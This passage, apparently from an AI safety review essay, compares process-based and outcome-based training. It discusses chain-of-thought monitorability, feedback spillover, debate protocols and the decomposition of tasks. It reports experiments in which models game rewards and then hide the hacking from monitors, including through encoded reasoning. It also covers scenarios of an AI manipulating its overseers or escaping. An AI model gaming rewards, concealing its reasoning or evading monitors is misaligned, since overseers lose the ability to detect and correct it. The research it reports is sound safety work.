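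1. The pair answers the same question several times (four in the experiments), and a checker scores each joint answer.
2. The Solver answers the question the same number of times without the Thinker's reasoning, and the checker scores those answers too.
3. For each pair of runs, the trainer subtracts the Solver's solo score from the joint score. The difference is the Thinker's credit.
4. The trainer rescales this credit using its running average and spread, limits extreme values, and compares it with the Thinker's credit in the other runs on that question.
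5. The Solver receives a mixture of the joint and solo scores. The joint score counts for more if the Thinker has been helpful in the past.
6. An ordinary training algorithm updates each agent with its own reward.

The Solver needs separate treatment because removing it would leave no answer to score. For the Thinker, the comparison has four possible outcomes if a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0:

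| Joint answer | Solver alone | Thinker's shared reward | Thinker's credit before rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |

With one training algorithm, CCPO beat a shared reward on the MATH500 test for all four models, by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points. But on another test, AMC23, one of those models scored 45.0% with CCPO and 57.5% with the shared reward. These are single runs, and CCPO also used more computation. Removing the Thinker after training lowered the scores of the three pairs tested by 1.4 to 4.6 points, so the Solver could achieve most of a pair's score alone.

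Longer pipelines would make the comparison harder. Each step needs its own set of extra runs, and removing the search step from a literature review leaves it with nothing to review. Some related methods avoid the reruns by using a language model to predict what would have happened. Zhang warns that the resulting credit reflects that model's predictions unless someone checks it against real reruns.

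CCPO does not change what the Thinker is trained to achieve. Subtracting the solo score, b, removes b × ∇ log π(m) from the Thinker's update, where m is the Thinker's message. The Solver produced b without seeing m, so the average of this term is b times the sum of π(m)∇ log π(m) over all messages. That sum is zero because it equals the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1. Li and colleagues use this to prove that subtracting the solo score leaves the average update unchanged, and that it reduces noise when the solo score is a good enough baseline. The later rescaling changes how much each run counts, but the Thinker still receives credit only through the final answer.

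CCPO therefore makes outcome-based credit more precise without judging whether a step is itself sound. If the Thinker wrote in a private code that helped the Solver, it would earn full credit. A counterfactual comparison would likewise reward a screening call that drops awkward trials, if dropping them raised the summary's rating. The method of Xie and colleagues does judge the step itself. With their example weights, the tokens of a faulty step in a correct solution earn 1 instead of 2, even if the fault didn't affect the answer.

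## The case for rewarding results and leaving the reasoning ungraded

Some safety researchers favour outcome-based training for the sake of oversight rather than performance. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the model gets no reward for making its reasoning look good, so people can read the reasoning for warning signs, such as a plan to cheat. If the trainer also scores the reasoning, a model that cheats can get a higher reward by leaving the plan out.

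Ought wanted a judge to score every step so that the steps would keep their plain meaning. In the opposing view, scoring the steps makes them untrustworthy, so a judge may read them only if nothing it finds affects the reward. In 2025 Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, disputed a claim that safety researchers had once agreed to put process-based training first. Shah recalled that many people at OpenAI were explicitly keen to avoid it for this reason. Shah, who worked on MONA, still favoured process-based training, mainly for long tasks with no clear test of success.

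### Why unscored reasoning might stay readable

The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), by about forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, makes this argument. It compares a chain of thought to the numbers inside a neural network. Outcome-based training shapes both only through their contribution to the answer, so both may contain things that the trainer penalises in the answer, such as an intention to misbehave.

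The chain of thought, unlike the numbers, is in English, and the model may need it for hard tasks. Almost all leading language models are transformers, which pass each word fragment through a fixed number of layers. Results from a late layer can return to an early one only if the model writes something down and reads it back. A long enough series of steps, each depending on the one before, must therefore pass through the text. People can usually understand that text because the model learned to write from human language.

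Korbak and colleagues distinguish this need to reason in writing from a mere tendency to do so. Models often write out their reasoning even on the many tasks that don't require it, and a monitor (a program, usually another language model, that reads the reasoning and flags suspicious cases) can still catch misbehaviour there. The tendency is a weaker safeguard than the need, because a model could lose the habit without losing any ability. Even on hard tasks, the part of the reasoning that reveals misbehaviour may be short enough for the model to do without writing it down.

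They didn't claim that leaving the reasoning ungraded would be enough. Heavy outcome-based training might make the reasoning less like ordinary English, and rewarding pleasing answers might affect the reasoning too, because the same weights produce both. They also conceded that process supervision might improve a model's behaviour so much that developers should accept some loss of readability.

### Penalising bad thoughts

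In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested what happens when the reward covers the reasoning. They trained a model on tasks that allowed reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers would reject, and they lowered the reward when a monitor found signs of hacking in the chain of thought. The model learned to hack without showing those signs. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues, 2025) found that penalising particular words in reasoning steps can teach a model to disguise the same steps, for instance by writing "R" and "L" in place of "Heads" and "Tails".

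OpenAI's experiment is strong evidence against keeping a reward for the final result and adding a penalty for bad reasoning. The hack still earned the outcome reward, so the model did best by continuing to hack while hiding the thought behind it. Ought's proposal removes the outcome reward, so training would no longer reward a hack for producing a successful result. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about purely process-based training.

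Baker and colleagues recommended against training the reasoning to look good. They proposed that developers who want to penalise bad behaviour use monitors that see only the output.

### When a penalty on the output reaches the reasoning

Drori, Marks and colleagues (2026), in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, tested that proposal and found that the reasoning changed anyway. They call the effect feedback spillover, and it follows from the outcome-based update rule. Let c be the reasoning and o the output that follows it. Let T(o) be the reward for completing the task and P(o) the penalty for something objectionable in the output. The update is then

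(T(o) − P(o)) × [∇ log π(c) + ∇ log π(o | c)]

where π(o | c) is the probability of the output given the reasoning. The monitor never reads c, but its penalty multiplies both terms in the brackets.

Penalizing the output can change the reasoning in two ways. The term for the output trains the model to write outputs that avoid the penalty, and this habit can carry over to the reasoning because the same weights write both. The term for the reasoning makes reasoning more likely when it leads to fewer penalties. Later text depends on earlier text, so reasoning that avoids a penalized subject tends to lead to an output that avoids it too, and training therefore favors such reasoning.

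Each route has its own remedy. Using one model to write the reasoning and another to write the output stops habits from spreading through shared weights. The researchers call this "mind and face". Deleting P(o) from the multiplier on ∇ log π(c) ensures that the reasoning is rewarded only for completing the task. They call this "reward targeting".

They tried both remedies in three settings, using Qwen models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and averaging ten runs for each result.

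| Task | What the trainer penalised in the output | What happened to the reasoning | With both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit the answer to a puzzle by running a checking script | The word "verifier" or, in other runs, any talk of reading the script's code | Fewer mentions of reading the answer from the script | Spillover disappeared and reward stayed high |
| Factor the derivative of a polynomial | The fully expanded derivative | The expanded derivative vanished | Most of it returned, at the same reward |
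| Answer a question that comes with a hint | Any mention of the hint | Far fewer mentions of the hint | Mentions returned, but reward fell almost to zero |

In the puzzle task, the researchers randomised the correct answer, so the model could succeed reliably only by reading it from the script. The model nearly always submitted the right answer, so it was still reading the script even when its reasoning no longer mentioned doing so. In the hint task, the correct answer was also random, and only the hint revealed it.

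The polynomial task differs because a model can use the product rule to factor the derivative without expanding it, and the prompt contained examples of this. If the expanded form is missing from the reasoning, the model may have stopped using it, in which case a monitor has missed nothing. When a reader raised this point, Drori and colleagues agreed that the task does not show obfuscation, only that a penalty on the output can greatly change how a model reasons. They revised the paper to make this clearer.

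The remedies improved both monitorability and performance over ordinary training on only two of the three tasks, though the paper's abstract suggests a more general improvement. On the third, the hint task, each remedy alone preserved the mentions of the hint but lowered the reward, and combining them left almost no reward.

A commenter on an early version of the work thought the setting was too artificial to cause much alarm. The cheat took little or no reasoning, the model had to cheat every time to earn the reward, and models trained with a language model as judge solved 11 percentage points fewer puzzles than those trained without a penalty. The researchers replied that they had not needed to search for settings that produced the effect. In one run with four times as much training, the judge's score for the reasoning fell even lower and the model solved 87% of the puzzles, above the 82.6%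 average of the shorter runs. Although this is only one run, it weakens the hope that hiding things from a judge will always reduce a model's performance.

### Messages between the steps of a pipeline

Spillover is harder to avoid in a pipeline because every intermediate message is one step's output and the next step's input. Even if nobody grades a message directly, outcome-based training still shapes it through the final reward.

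If readers of the iron review prefer confident summaries, training can teach the screening call to drop trials that would make the summary less confident. This can happen even when each call has its own weights, because the summary depends on the screening call's decisions. If the calls share weights, as in the pipelines of Ziems and colleagues, training the summary call to write confidently may also make the screening call more confident.

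Separate models would close only the route through shared weights. Reward targeting could close the other route, but the trainer would have to split the final score into a part for being right and a part for looking good, and pass back only the first. A human reader's rating is usually one number that mixes the two. The trainer could instead withhold the final reward from earlier steps, as MONA does and tests in its loan experiment. But a step with no final reward and no local score has a multiplier of zero and learns nothing. It needs a local judge to read and grade its messages, which were supposed to go ungraded.

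The position still holds when a rule checks whether the final answer is correct and nothing else affects the reward, because training then pushes messages to be useful without pushing them to look innocent. The experiments by Drori and colleagues all add a penalty for appearances, so they aren't evidence against this case. Drori and colleagues also point out that their results don't contradict earlier findings that reasoning stays visible when the model needs it to complete the task. A pipeline can increase the model's need for visible reasoning by isolating its steps, but isolation doesn't rule out private codes. Also, few literature reviews end in an answer that a rule can check.

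Spillover is also a problem for Ought's side. A modern language model usually writes a chain of thought before its message, so the message is the output of that reasoning. A local judge who penalises certain screening verdicts may therefore change the reasoning behind them without reading it. Scoring the steps separately may keep the messages meaningful but make the reasoning within each step less candid.

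### Readable reasoning by late 2026

The early evidence on large models was encouraging. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) tested whether a monitor could detect particular facts about a model's behaviour, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer. The score multiplies the share of true cases the monitor flags by the share of other cases it correctly leaves unflagged, so random guessing gets 0.25. Monitors that read only the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. More reinforcement learning did not materially lower the scores of OpenAI's largest models, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor.

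Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, followed two much smaller models through training that rewarded correct answers and correct format. Scores on the same kind of measure often rose early, but later changes depended on the training data. When the models trained only on mathematics problems, the score rose by 0.11 within 300 steps and then fell by 0.04. With a broad mixture of tasks, it rose by 0.15 and later by another 0.09. The researchers attribute the gains mainly to a narrower range of responses and more attention to the prompt. They found no sign that the answers had come to depend more on the reasoning, so a rising score is less reassuring than it looks.

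In October 2026, Yan and Hewitt (2026) challenged the position more directly in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They left the reasoning ungraded and penalized nothing for its appearance, but they rewarded something other than what each task asked for. One task asked for a response within a word limit but rewarded responses that exceeded it. Another asked for a fair comparison of two answers but rewarded choosing whichever came from Google's Gemini. A third asked for working code but rewarded programs that passed some tests and failed others.

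By the end of training, the models did what was rewarded 87% of the time on average, compared with 5% for models trained on the correct reward. The monitor flagged only 18% of these cases. In the word-limit task, a model could reason about staying within the limit and then write three times as much, because that was rewarded, even though it had no incentive to hide anything. In a screening call, a model could likewise reason fairly about a trial and then return whichever verdict tends to improve the summary.

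These hacks take little planning, so the results reflect a model's tendency to think out loud more than its need to. The results still matter for pipelines, where most steps are small. Yan and Hewitt found a partial remedy that doesn't grade the reasoning. They had a language model look at training samples and their rewards, guess what the reward was for, and add the guess to the prompt. The models then often wrote about the real reward, and the monitoring scores rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure.

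Developers have also had trouble keeping the reasoning ungraded. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* disclosed that graders had seen the reasoning in some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, despite a company policy against it. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability. Redwood Research mostly agreed in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, but noted that the tests could have missed a small and dangerous change, such as a model learning to stop mentioning a rare misaligned goal. Redwood also thought that spillover from outputs might well matter more than the accidental grading.

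Anthropic made a similar mistake on a larger scale. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and also affected two earlier models. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's do, but did not think these accidents were the main cause. Greenblatt suspected that the models do not strongly distinguish thinking from output, so training on one affects the other.

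By December 2026, models had less need to write their reasoning down. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes. Many steps in a literature review would take a person less than 40 minutes, so if the result extends beyond mathematics, a model could complete them without writing down any reasoning.

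AISI also found that recent models are better at omitting specified content from their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. The tests do not show how often models omit content unprompted. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

Some researchers have responded by giving up the rule against grading the reasoning. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes a reward for models that disclose what influenced them. The trainer adds an influence to the prompt, and the model earns 4 points if it follows the influence in its answer and discloses this in its reasoning. It loses 2 points if it does only one of these and scores 0 if it does neither. The scheme encourages disclosure, but it also rewards a model more for openly giving in to the influence than for ignoring it.

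In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) avoid using a monitor's verdict as a reward, since a model could learn to fool the monitor. They instead reward a chain of thought for making the model's output easier to predict than other chains of thought for the same prompt do. Reasoning written in a private code could also earn this reward, so they add a penalty when training changes which outputs follow from given reasoning. They tried the method on a model that had learned to hide its failures on programming tests from a monitor. The monitor still missed most hacks, but the share it caught rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, while false alarms rose from 2.9% to 3.9%.

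## The case that supervising steps secures less than it promises

Critics of process-based training mostly accept that it changes which behaviour earns a reward, but they doubt that this makes a system safe. A model can do unseen work inside a step, and an overseer who judges steps by their likely effects may bring the long-term aim back into training. Some problems also may not divide into steps that anyone can judge separately.

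### Unseen work inside a step

In *Thoughts on process-based supervision*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes recalls how the proposal first sounded. An AI developing a cheaper laser sensor for cars thinks, prints a proposed next step, carries it out, and repeats the process. Occasionally, people pick a printout at random, study it, and compare it with alternatives, and their rating becomes the training signal. Supposedly, anyone can learn what the AI is doing by reading the printouts.

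Byrnes objected that this confuses the procedure for training and running the AI with the hope that its printouts describe everything important that happens. An AI could spend its thinking time working out how to escape onto the internet, then print whatever message would help. It might do this because it wants good ratings, or something that usually accompanies them, and more power helps with almost any aim. The iron review has the same problem on a smaller scale, since readers see the verdict on a trial but not the computation that produced it.

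Byrnes at first assumed that the proposal must limit how much unseen computation happens between printouts. He needed a 7,000-word exchange with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, to establish that Karnofsky's version has no such limit. The AI may think privately for five hours and then propose an email, provided it has no contact with the internet or with people during that time. As a safeguard, an auditor rates the proposal on how good it looks in advance. The training update covers only the period since the previous step ended, so nothing that happens after the email goes out can reinforce the thinking that led to it.

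Byrnes's objection applies more to Karnofsky's version, which leaves room for five hours of scheming, than to Ought's, whose small components allow much less unseen computation. But Byrnes doubts that an AI restricted in this way could get much useful work done.

### What cutting the credit achieves

Byrnes concedes that Karnofsky's version removes one source of danger. An AI with no interest in power might happen to do something that gives it a little more money or access. If its project goes better as a result, outcome-based training reinforces the action, and over many rounds the AI may become bolder and more skilled at such actions. This cannot happen if the consequences of an action never feed back into training.

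Byrnes looked for flaws in this and found none that seemed serious. An AI might accidentally get out of its sealed environment while thinking and be rated higher for it, but ordinary computer security should prevent that. The AI will also learn to make its proposals look better than they are. Its explanations may become more elaborate and turn into subtle manipulation, or into disinformation about things the auditors can't check. Byrnes thought this was much less bad than an AI manipulating the auditors into helping it escape.

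Byrnes mainly worries that an AI could acquire long-term aims even though nobody rewards them. Predicting what a step will lead to helps the AI predict how an auditor will rate it, because the auditor's expectations bear some relation to what happens. The AI therefore learns to predict later events, and its predictions correlate with its rewards. Training may then leave it caring about the events themselves. Byrnes accepts that training would correct the AI if it ever gave up a good rating now for some later gain. But as long as wanting good ratings and wanting certain later events lead the AI to make the same proposals, training strengthens both aims. They may conflict only in an unfamiliar situation, such as the AI's first real chance to escape, and by then it is too late to correct the AI.

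This argument depends on what advanced AI turns out to be like. Byrnes expects systems that plan using a learned model of the world, much as Byrnes thinks human brains do, and accepts that readers who expect something else may reasonably disagree. Byrnes would share much of Karnofsky's optimism about a system trained almost entirely to imitate human writing, but would base that optimism on the imitation.

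Defenders of step-level supervision can make a weaker claim. Farquhar and colleagues, who developed MONA from essentially the same idea as Karnofsky's, agree that it comes with no guarantees. An agent might reason about its own situation and choose a single action that commits its future selves to a course it prefers, but they claim that training gives it no incentive to do so. Outcome-based training can produce dangerous aims by accident and can also reward them directly. Giving steps no credit for later outcomes removes the direct reward, though the aims could still arise by accident. Byrnes allows that outcome-based training may well be worse, but expects step-level supervision to reduce an advanced AI's performance so much that the comparison hardly matters.

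A pipeline gets some further protection from starting each call afresh. A screening call that reads one trial and returns a verdict has no memory to carry a plan over to the next trial. This protection weakens as models get better at solving hard problems without writing out their reasoning, because a short step may then involve a lot of unwritten reasoning.

### Approval that looks ahead

Karnofsky's version and MONA reward a step for how useful it looks, so the overseer has to consider its future effects even if the training algorithm does not use later outcomes. In 2020 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued that this approach sacrifices a lot of performance and brings back most of the danger.

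Ngo's target was myopic training, in which an agent learns only from the reward for its next action. Write M(s, a) for the overseer's approval of action a in situation s. The ordinary alternative is to give rewards R as events unfold and let the algorithm work out which earlier actions deserve credit. For any such R, there is a function Q\*(s, a) that gives the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a now and acts as well as possible from then on. If the action leads to situation s′, then

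Q\*(s, a) = R(s, a, s′) + γ × (the highest Q\* available in s′)

where γ is a number up to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. (If chance affects what happens next, the right-hand side is an average.)

An overseer who wants good long-term results and can predict perfectly would set M, the approval given to each action, equal to Q\*, the action's optimal long-run value. An agent that maximises only its next approval then picks the same actions as an agent that maximises long-run reward. If planning ahead helps the long-run agent choose well, it also helps the myopic agent predict what the overseer will approve. Myopic training therefore does not guarantee that the agent will think only about the short term.

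Ngo showed that the equivalence also runs the other way. Put M in place of Q\* and rearrange:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ × (the highest M available in s′)

Suppose an overseer gives an email an approval of 5, the best action after it would get 4, and the discount factor γ is 1. The matching reward for the email is 5 − 4 = 1. Under ordinary training, the email's value is its reward of 1 plus the 4 still to come, which is 5 again. Every approval function is likewise the Q\* of some reward function, so every myopic training scheme has an ordinary counterpart that favours the same actions.

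Ngo also argued that myopic training does not stop an agent manipulating its overseer. An AI might write a novel one paragraph at a time, so that no paragraph is long enough to manipulate anyone. It could still plan a good novel that contains a lot of propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the opening paragraph, the overseer has to predict where the book is going. If the prediction is detailed enough, the overseer in effect reads the propaganda, is a little persuaded by it, and gives the opening a slightly higher score. A prediction too vague to have this effect may also be too vague for judging complicated work. Someone overseeing the construction of a rocket, for example, would need to know months ahead which nuts and bolts the design will require.

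In a similar example from Byrnes, an AI designing an aeroplane proposes to email the bolt supplier and ask what temperature was used to temper the steel. This may be an excellent idea, but an auditor who has not followed the design can't tell. Because the AI is trying only to please the auditor, the auditor must not only confirm that the proposal is sensible but also distinguish it from thousands of similar ones that would achieve nothing.

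### How far the equivalence reaches

In the iron review, suppose a judge gives a screening call 1 if its verdict matches the trial and 0 if it does not, and the next step can earn up to 1 whatever the verdict was. With γ at 1, the formula gives a matching long-run reward of 1 − 1 = 0 for a correct verdict and 0 − 1 = −1 for a wrong one. This reward penalizes every wrong verdict and contains no aim beyond the screening task, so the equivalence holds but is harmless here. One of Ngo's readers pointed out that even an agent that acts at random is acting optimally for some reward function, so the existence of a matching reward function is not by itself a sign of danger.

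How far Ngo's objection applies depends on how the overseer arrives at M. If an overseer approves of whatever seems likely to get the most berries picked, the AI can earn approval by gathering tools, land and money, just as it could if the reward were the berries. The objection therefore applies most directly to foresight approval. It applies less to Ought's pipelines, where a judge can compare an extract with the paper it came from without forecasting anything. But the quality of some pipeline steps depends entirely on what they lead to. A good search query is one that finds the right papers, and a good way of dividing a question is one that leads to a good answer.

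Even foresight approval matches outcome-based training only if the overseer predicts outcomes perfectly. Suppose an honest action would score 0.7 on the final measure, and the overseer expects 0.7. A trick would score 1 by fooling whoever does the measuring, but the overseer can't see how it would work and expects 0.2. Outcome-based training would reinforce the trick, while foresight approval would reinforce the honest action. But a brilliant move that the overseer doesn't understand could have the same scores as the trick, such as the move 37 that baffled experts in one of the games played by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. Foresight approval would fail to reinforce that move too, because the overseer can't see how it would work.

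Rohin Shah relied on this difference in a reply to Ngo. Shah agreed that myopic training need not lead to myopic thinking, but argued that small mistakes in a reward can encourage catastrophic behaviour, whereas small mistakes in approval probably won't. Shah's example was a boat-racing program that had learned to go round in circles because this earned points. A person approving each move would not have approved of the circling. Ngo answered that a person who noticed the problem could correct an ordinary reward too. Shah thought people were better at judging actions than at setting rewards, and expected the overseer, with help from other AI systems, to be more capable than the agent.

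Ngo had also conceded that the equivalence fails if the agent can interfere with its own training. If tampering would raise the reward at some later point, ordinary training teaches the agent to steer towards that point, while myopic training teaches it only to tamper when it gets the chance. Ngo thought this made little practical difference, since an AI able to tamper would probably have set out to do so.

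Ngo and Shah eventually agreed that they disagreed about whether people can judge an action without estimating its consequences. The answer probably varies by task. Ngo's argument shows that cutting off credit for later results doesn't guarantee a short-sighted agent. It doesn't show that training on real results is as safe as training on predicted ones, because an AI can exploit real results in ways that nobody predicted.

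### Can people divide hard problems?

Ought's best answer to Ngo is to use subtasks that can be judged by their own standards. This works only if hard problems contain such subtasks. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that they mostly don't, or at least not ones that people can find.

Wentworth was attacking a thought experiment by Paul Christiano, whose work on decomposition influenced both Ought and Karnofsky. In it, a person has only a short time to think about a question but can hand parts of it to copies of themselves, who can do the same, without limit. Wentworth called this an infinite bureaucracy and asked why anyone would expect it to work better than existing bureaucracies. The piece was a deliberately one-sided rant, and Wentworth warned that it was not a considered view.

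Its main evidence comes from ordinary business. An owner who knows what a contract should achieve hires a lawyer who knows how to write one. Wentworth would expect a better contract from an owner who is also a legal expert, because one person needs to have both kinds of knowledge. The same goes for a product designer working with a programmer. Companies have long had strong reasons to solve this problem, but they have no general solution. One commenter, who had worked on laser hardware, described the same difficulty. Ten people can design something better than any one of them could, but only by constantly explaining things to each other, since the best fix for a fault in the laser may be a different algorithm. The commenter argued that replacing them with a hundred people who each spend a tenth of the time would wreck the project.

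Wentworth also thought that a large enough tree would select for persuasive messages. Somewhere far down the tree, a copy ignores its task and reports that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. If the copy above finds the message compelling, it passes it on, whether or not it is true. With enough copies, the messages that reach the top will be the ones copies are most inclined to pass on, even if everybody involved is honest.

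Shah again disagreed, arguing that the parts of an AI system can be copies of one model trained to do the task, so they have fewer rival interests than a company's staff. He added that developers can put a great deal of effort into one good procedure for working together and reuse it in every copy, while a company has to train each employee. Another commenter pointed out that economists usually attribute the inefficiency of organisations to people wanting different things. Wentworth accepted the point about reusing procedures, but replied that start-ups of about twenty people who all want the same thing still have trouble coordinating, because it is hard to know how much an action burdens someone else.

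Wentworth accepted that some work divides well, and gave production lines and competitive markets as examples. The objection was to relying on decomposition for AI alignment as a whole, where one indivisible part might spoil the result. That objection is weaker against a literature review, which consists largely of asking the same few questions about many separate papers.

### Ought's relay experiment

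Wentworth also cited an experiment that Ought ran with human volunteers between September and November 2018, described in *Solving math problems by relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020). The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that require both mathematical insight and a working program. The first player had ten minutes to write notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. The next player then took over both. The relay ended when someone got the right answer, which the website could confirm. A player working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes.

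The 103 programmers started 40 problems and solved four. They worked for 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, which is about what one person might have needed. But they spread the time unevenly, and only 25 problems had more than five players. The longest relay, with 41 players, failed with much of the work done, probably because one line of code gave the first digit of a number the wrong setting. The mistake was still there when the last player finished because nobody had been able to find it in ten minutes.

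Other relays went better. On one problem, players built quickly on each other's work and reached the right answer in three attempts. On another, 13 attempts produced an answer that was off by only about one part in a hundred million. Players also invented ways to help their successors, such as labelling notes so that later players knew what to skip. One participant remembered using a whole turn to read a ten-page document, and made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime.

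A participant gave Wentworth a bleaker account, saying that the notes were mostly useless and that eventually one person would ignore them and solve the whole problem in a single turn. Wentworth thought the experiment confirmed that people can't factor problems well. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that relays of inexperienced players were probably less efficient than people working alone. They had not compared the two rigorously, and practice might have helped. Goldhaber later said that the result was not very informative, because the choice of problems, the teams or the software could have caused it.

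The relay was also a poor test of factored cognition. Ought's *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018) calls it a short exploratory project that did not impose a structure of questions and subquestions. Everyone saw the original problem and everything written so far, so no subtask was isolated from the rest. Ought built a separate program, Mosaic, for experiments in which people would see only their own part. Shah, who supported research on decomposition, predicted before any games began that ten-minute turns would be far too short for one of the harder problems. A language model can also read ten pages of notes in seconds, so reading time, which hurt the human players most, is hardly a problem for a pipeline. The undetected bug is more relevant, because it shows how a small local error can ruin a long piece of work that many people have looked at.

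### Flaws that nobody can find

Hidden errors are worse when someone benefits from them. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on experiments with debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for different answers before a human judge. Each debater breaks its case into smaller claims, the debate moves to one of them, and this repeats until the claim is simple enough for the judge to decide. The judge needs to check only that final claim, because an honest debater is supposed to steer the debate to the error in the opponent's case.

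Human debaters playing both roles found that a dishonest debater can defeat this by building an argument with so many steps that neither side knows which one is false. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong and that at least one must be. A dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument, so the judge cannot tell the two cases apart. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

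The researchers illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that mathematicians know is not prime. To argue that it is prime, the dishonest debater picks some number X and claims both that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. At least one claim must be false, but nobody has factored RSA-2048, so the honest debater doesn't know which to attack. A judge could probably see through this example, because proving that a number is not prime is known to be much easier than factoring it. Obfuscated arguments about everyday physics were harder to see through, and the researchers constructed them for every physics question they were studying.

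The debater can pick a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, argue for it, and repeat the process. If the answer is wrong, the debater soon has a collection of plausible false claims to build on. In honest arguments, the judge saw little contrast between the two sides. In one such argument, their probability estimates for the simplest claims differed by at most a few percentage points, with one side at almost 100% and the other at 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to decide correctly.

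If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, but nobody knows which, a judge who checks ten at random has a 1% chance of finding it. Step-level training has a related problem even without dishonesty. If each of 1,000 steps is independently right 99.9% of the time, every judge will be impressed with every step, but the chance that all 1,000 are right is about 37%.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that overseers can trust an argument only if it is short enough for them to find a single flaw, or robust enough that its conclusion holds unless it has many flaws. They thought many important decisions rest on arguments that are neither, and that this limits both debate and decomposition methods in general. An expert's confidence often comes from experience that no explicit argument reproduces.

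A pipeline is less exposed to obfuscated arguments than a debate, for two reasons. The debaters built such arguments because they wanted to win, whereas a model scored only on its own step gains no reward by favoring a particular conclusion. Outcome-based training on readers' ratings does supply that incentive. The second reason depends on the structure of the task. If ten sound trials agree about iron supplements, one wrong screening verdict will seldom change the summary. A thirty-year forecast in which every stage depends on the one before is much more vulnerable to a single error, and Ought most wanted to use step-level training for tasks of that kind.

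### An answer from prover-estimator debate

Five years later, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed rules under which an honest opponent does not have to find the flaw. They call the two players Alice and Bob:

1. Alice divides her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob states a probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or right.
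4. That subclaim becomes the new claim, and the players repeat the process.
5. In each round a judge checks whether Bob's new probabilities fit the one he gave for the claim above. In the last round the judge decides the remaining claim directly.

Alice gains points when Bob is wrong in the direction she predicted and loses them otherwise. Bob's score is the reverse of hers. The stakes grow by a fixed factor each round. If that factor is 3, Alice might lose 3 points and then 9 while Bob keeps up a false story, but she wins 27 in the round where he has to return to the truth.

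An honest Bob can now answer an obfuscated argument by admitting uncertainty. Suppose Alice presents a huge, messy piece of code and says it works. Bob can't point to the bug, but he can assign low probabilities to her claims about parts of the code. Alice doesn't know where the bug is either, so her guesses about which of his probabilities are wrong are no better than chance, and on average she gains almost nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do this with computing power comparable to Alice's.

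The drawback is that Bob can also defeat some honest arguments. Alice is sure to win with a true claim only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't have a large effect on the main claim. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) explains that several independent pieces of evidence can make an argument stable, because the conclusion holds as long as enough of them do. The rules favor rejecting unstable arguments. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected an error in the main theorem that came from the earlier version's definition of stability.

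Beth Barnes admired the mathematics but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem. The protocol does not solve the examples in the 2020 report. Its stability condition excludes any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. Geoffrey Irving agreed that nobody yet knows how often important questions have stable arguments. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, still lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate needs before it could support a case for safety. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) connects the stability condition to an established measure of how easily changes in a function's inputs alter its output.

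Training has not yet confirmed the theory. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to play the prover and the estimator on questions about long passages of text. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover hardly changed. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way models learn. They say the problem is not merely one of scale, but they also list the small models among the likely causes. In the transcript they print, the subclaims have little to do with the claim they are supposed to support. They did not test obfuscated arguments. The experiment shows that the method is hard to get working with weak models, but it provides little evidence about strong ones.

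Even a successful version of prover-estimator debate would not be process-based training in Ought's sense. Alice's reward is the sum of her points over all rounds, so training credits her first division of the claim with everything that follows from it. It would be process-based in Karnofsky's sense, though, because the reward comes from judgements made during the argument, not from events in the outside world. The method gives up the strict separation of steps to catch errors that judges of separate steps would miss.

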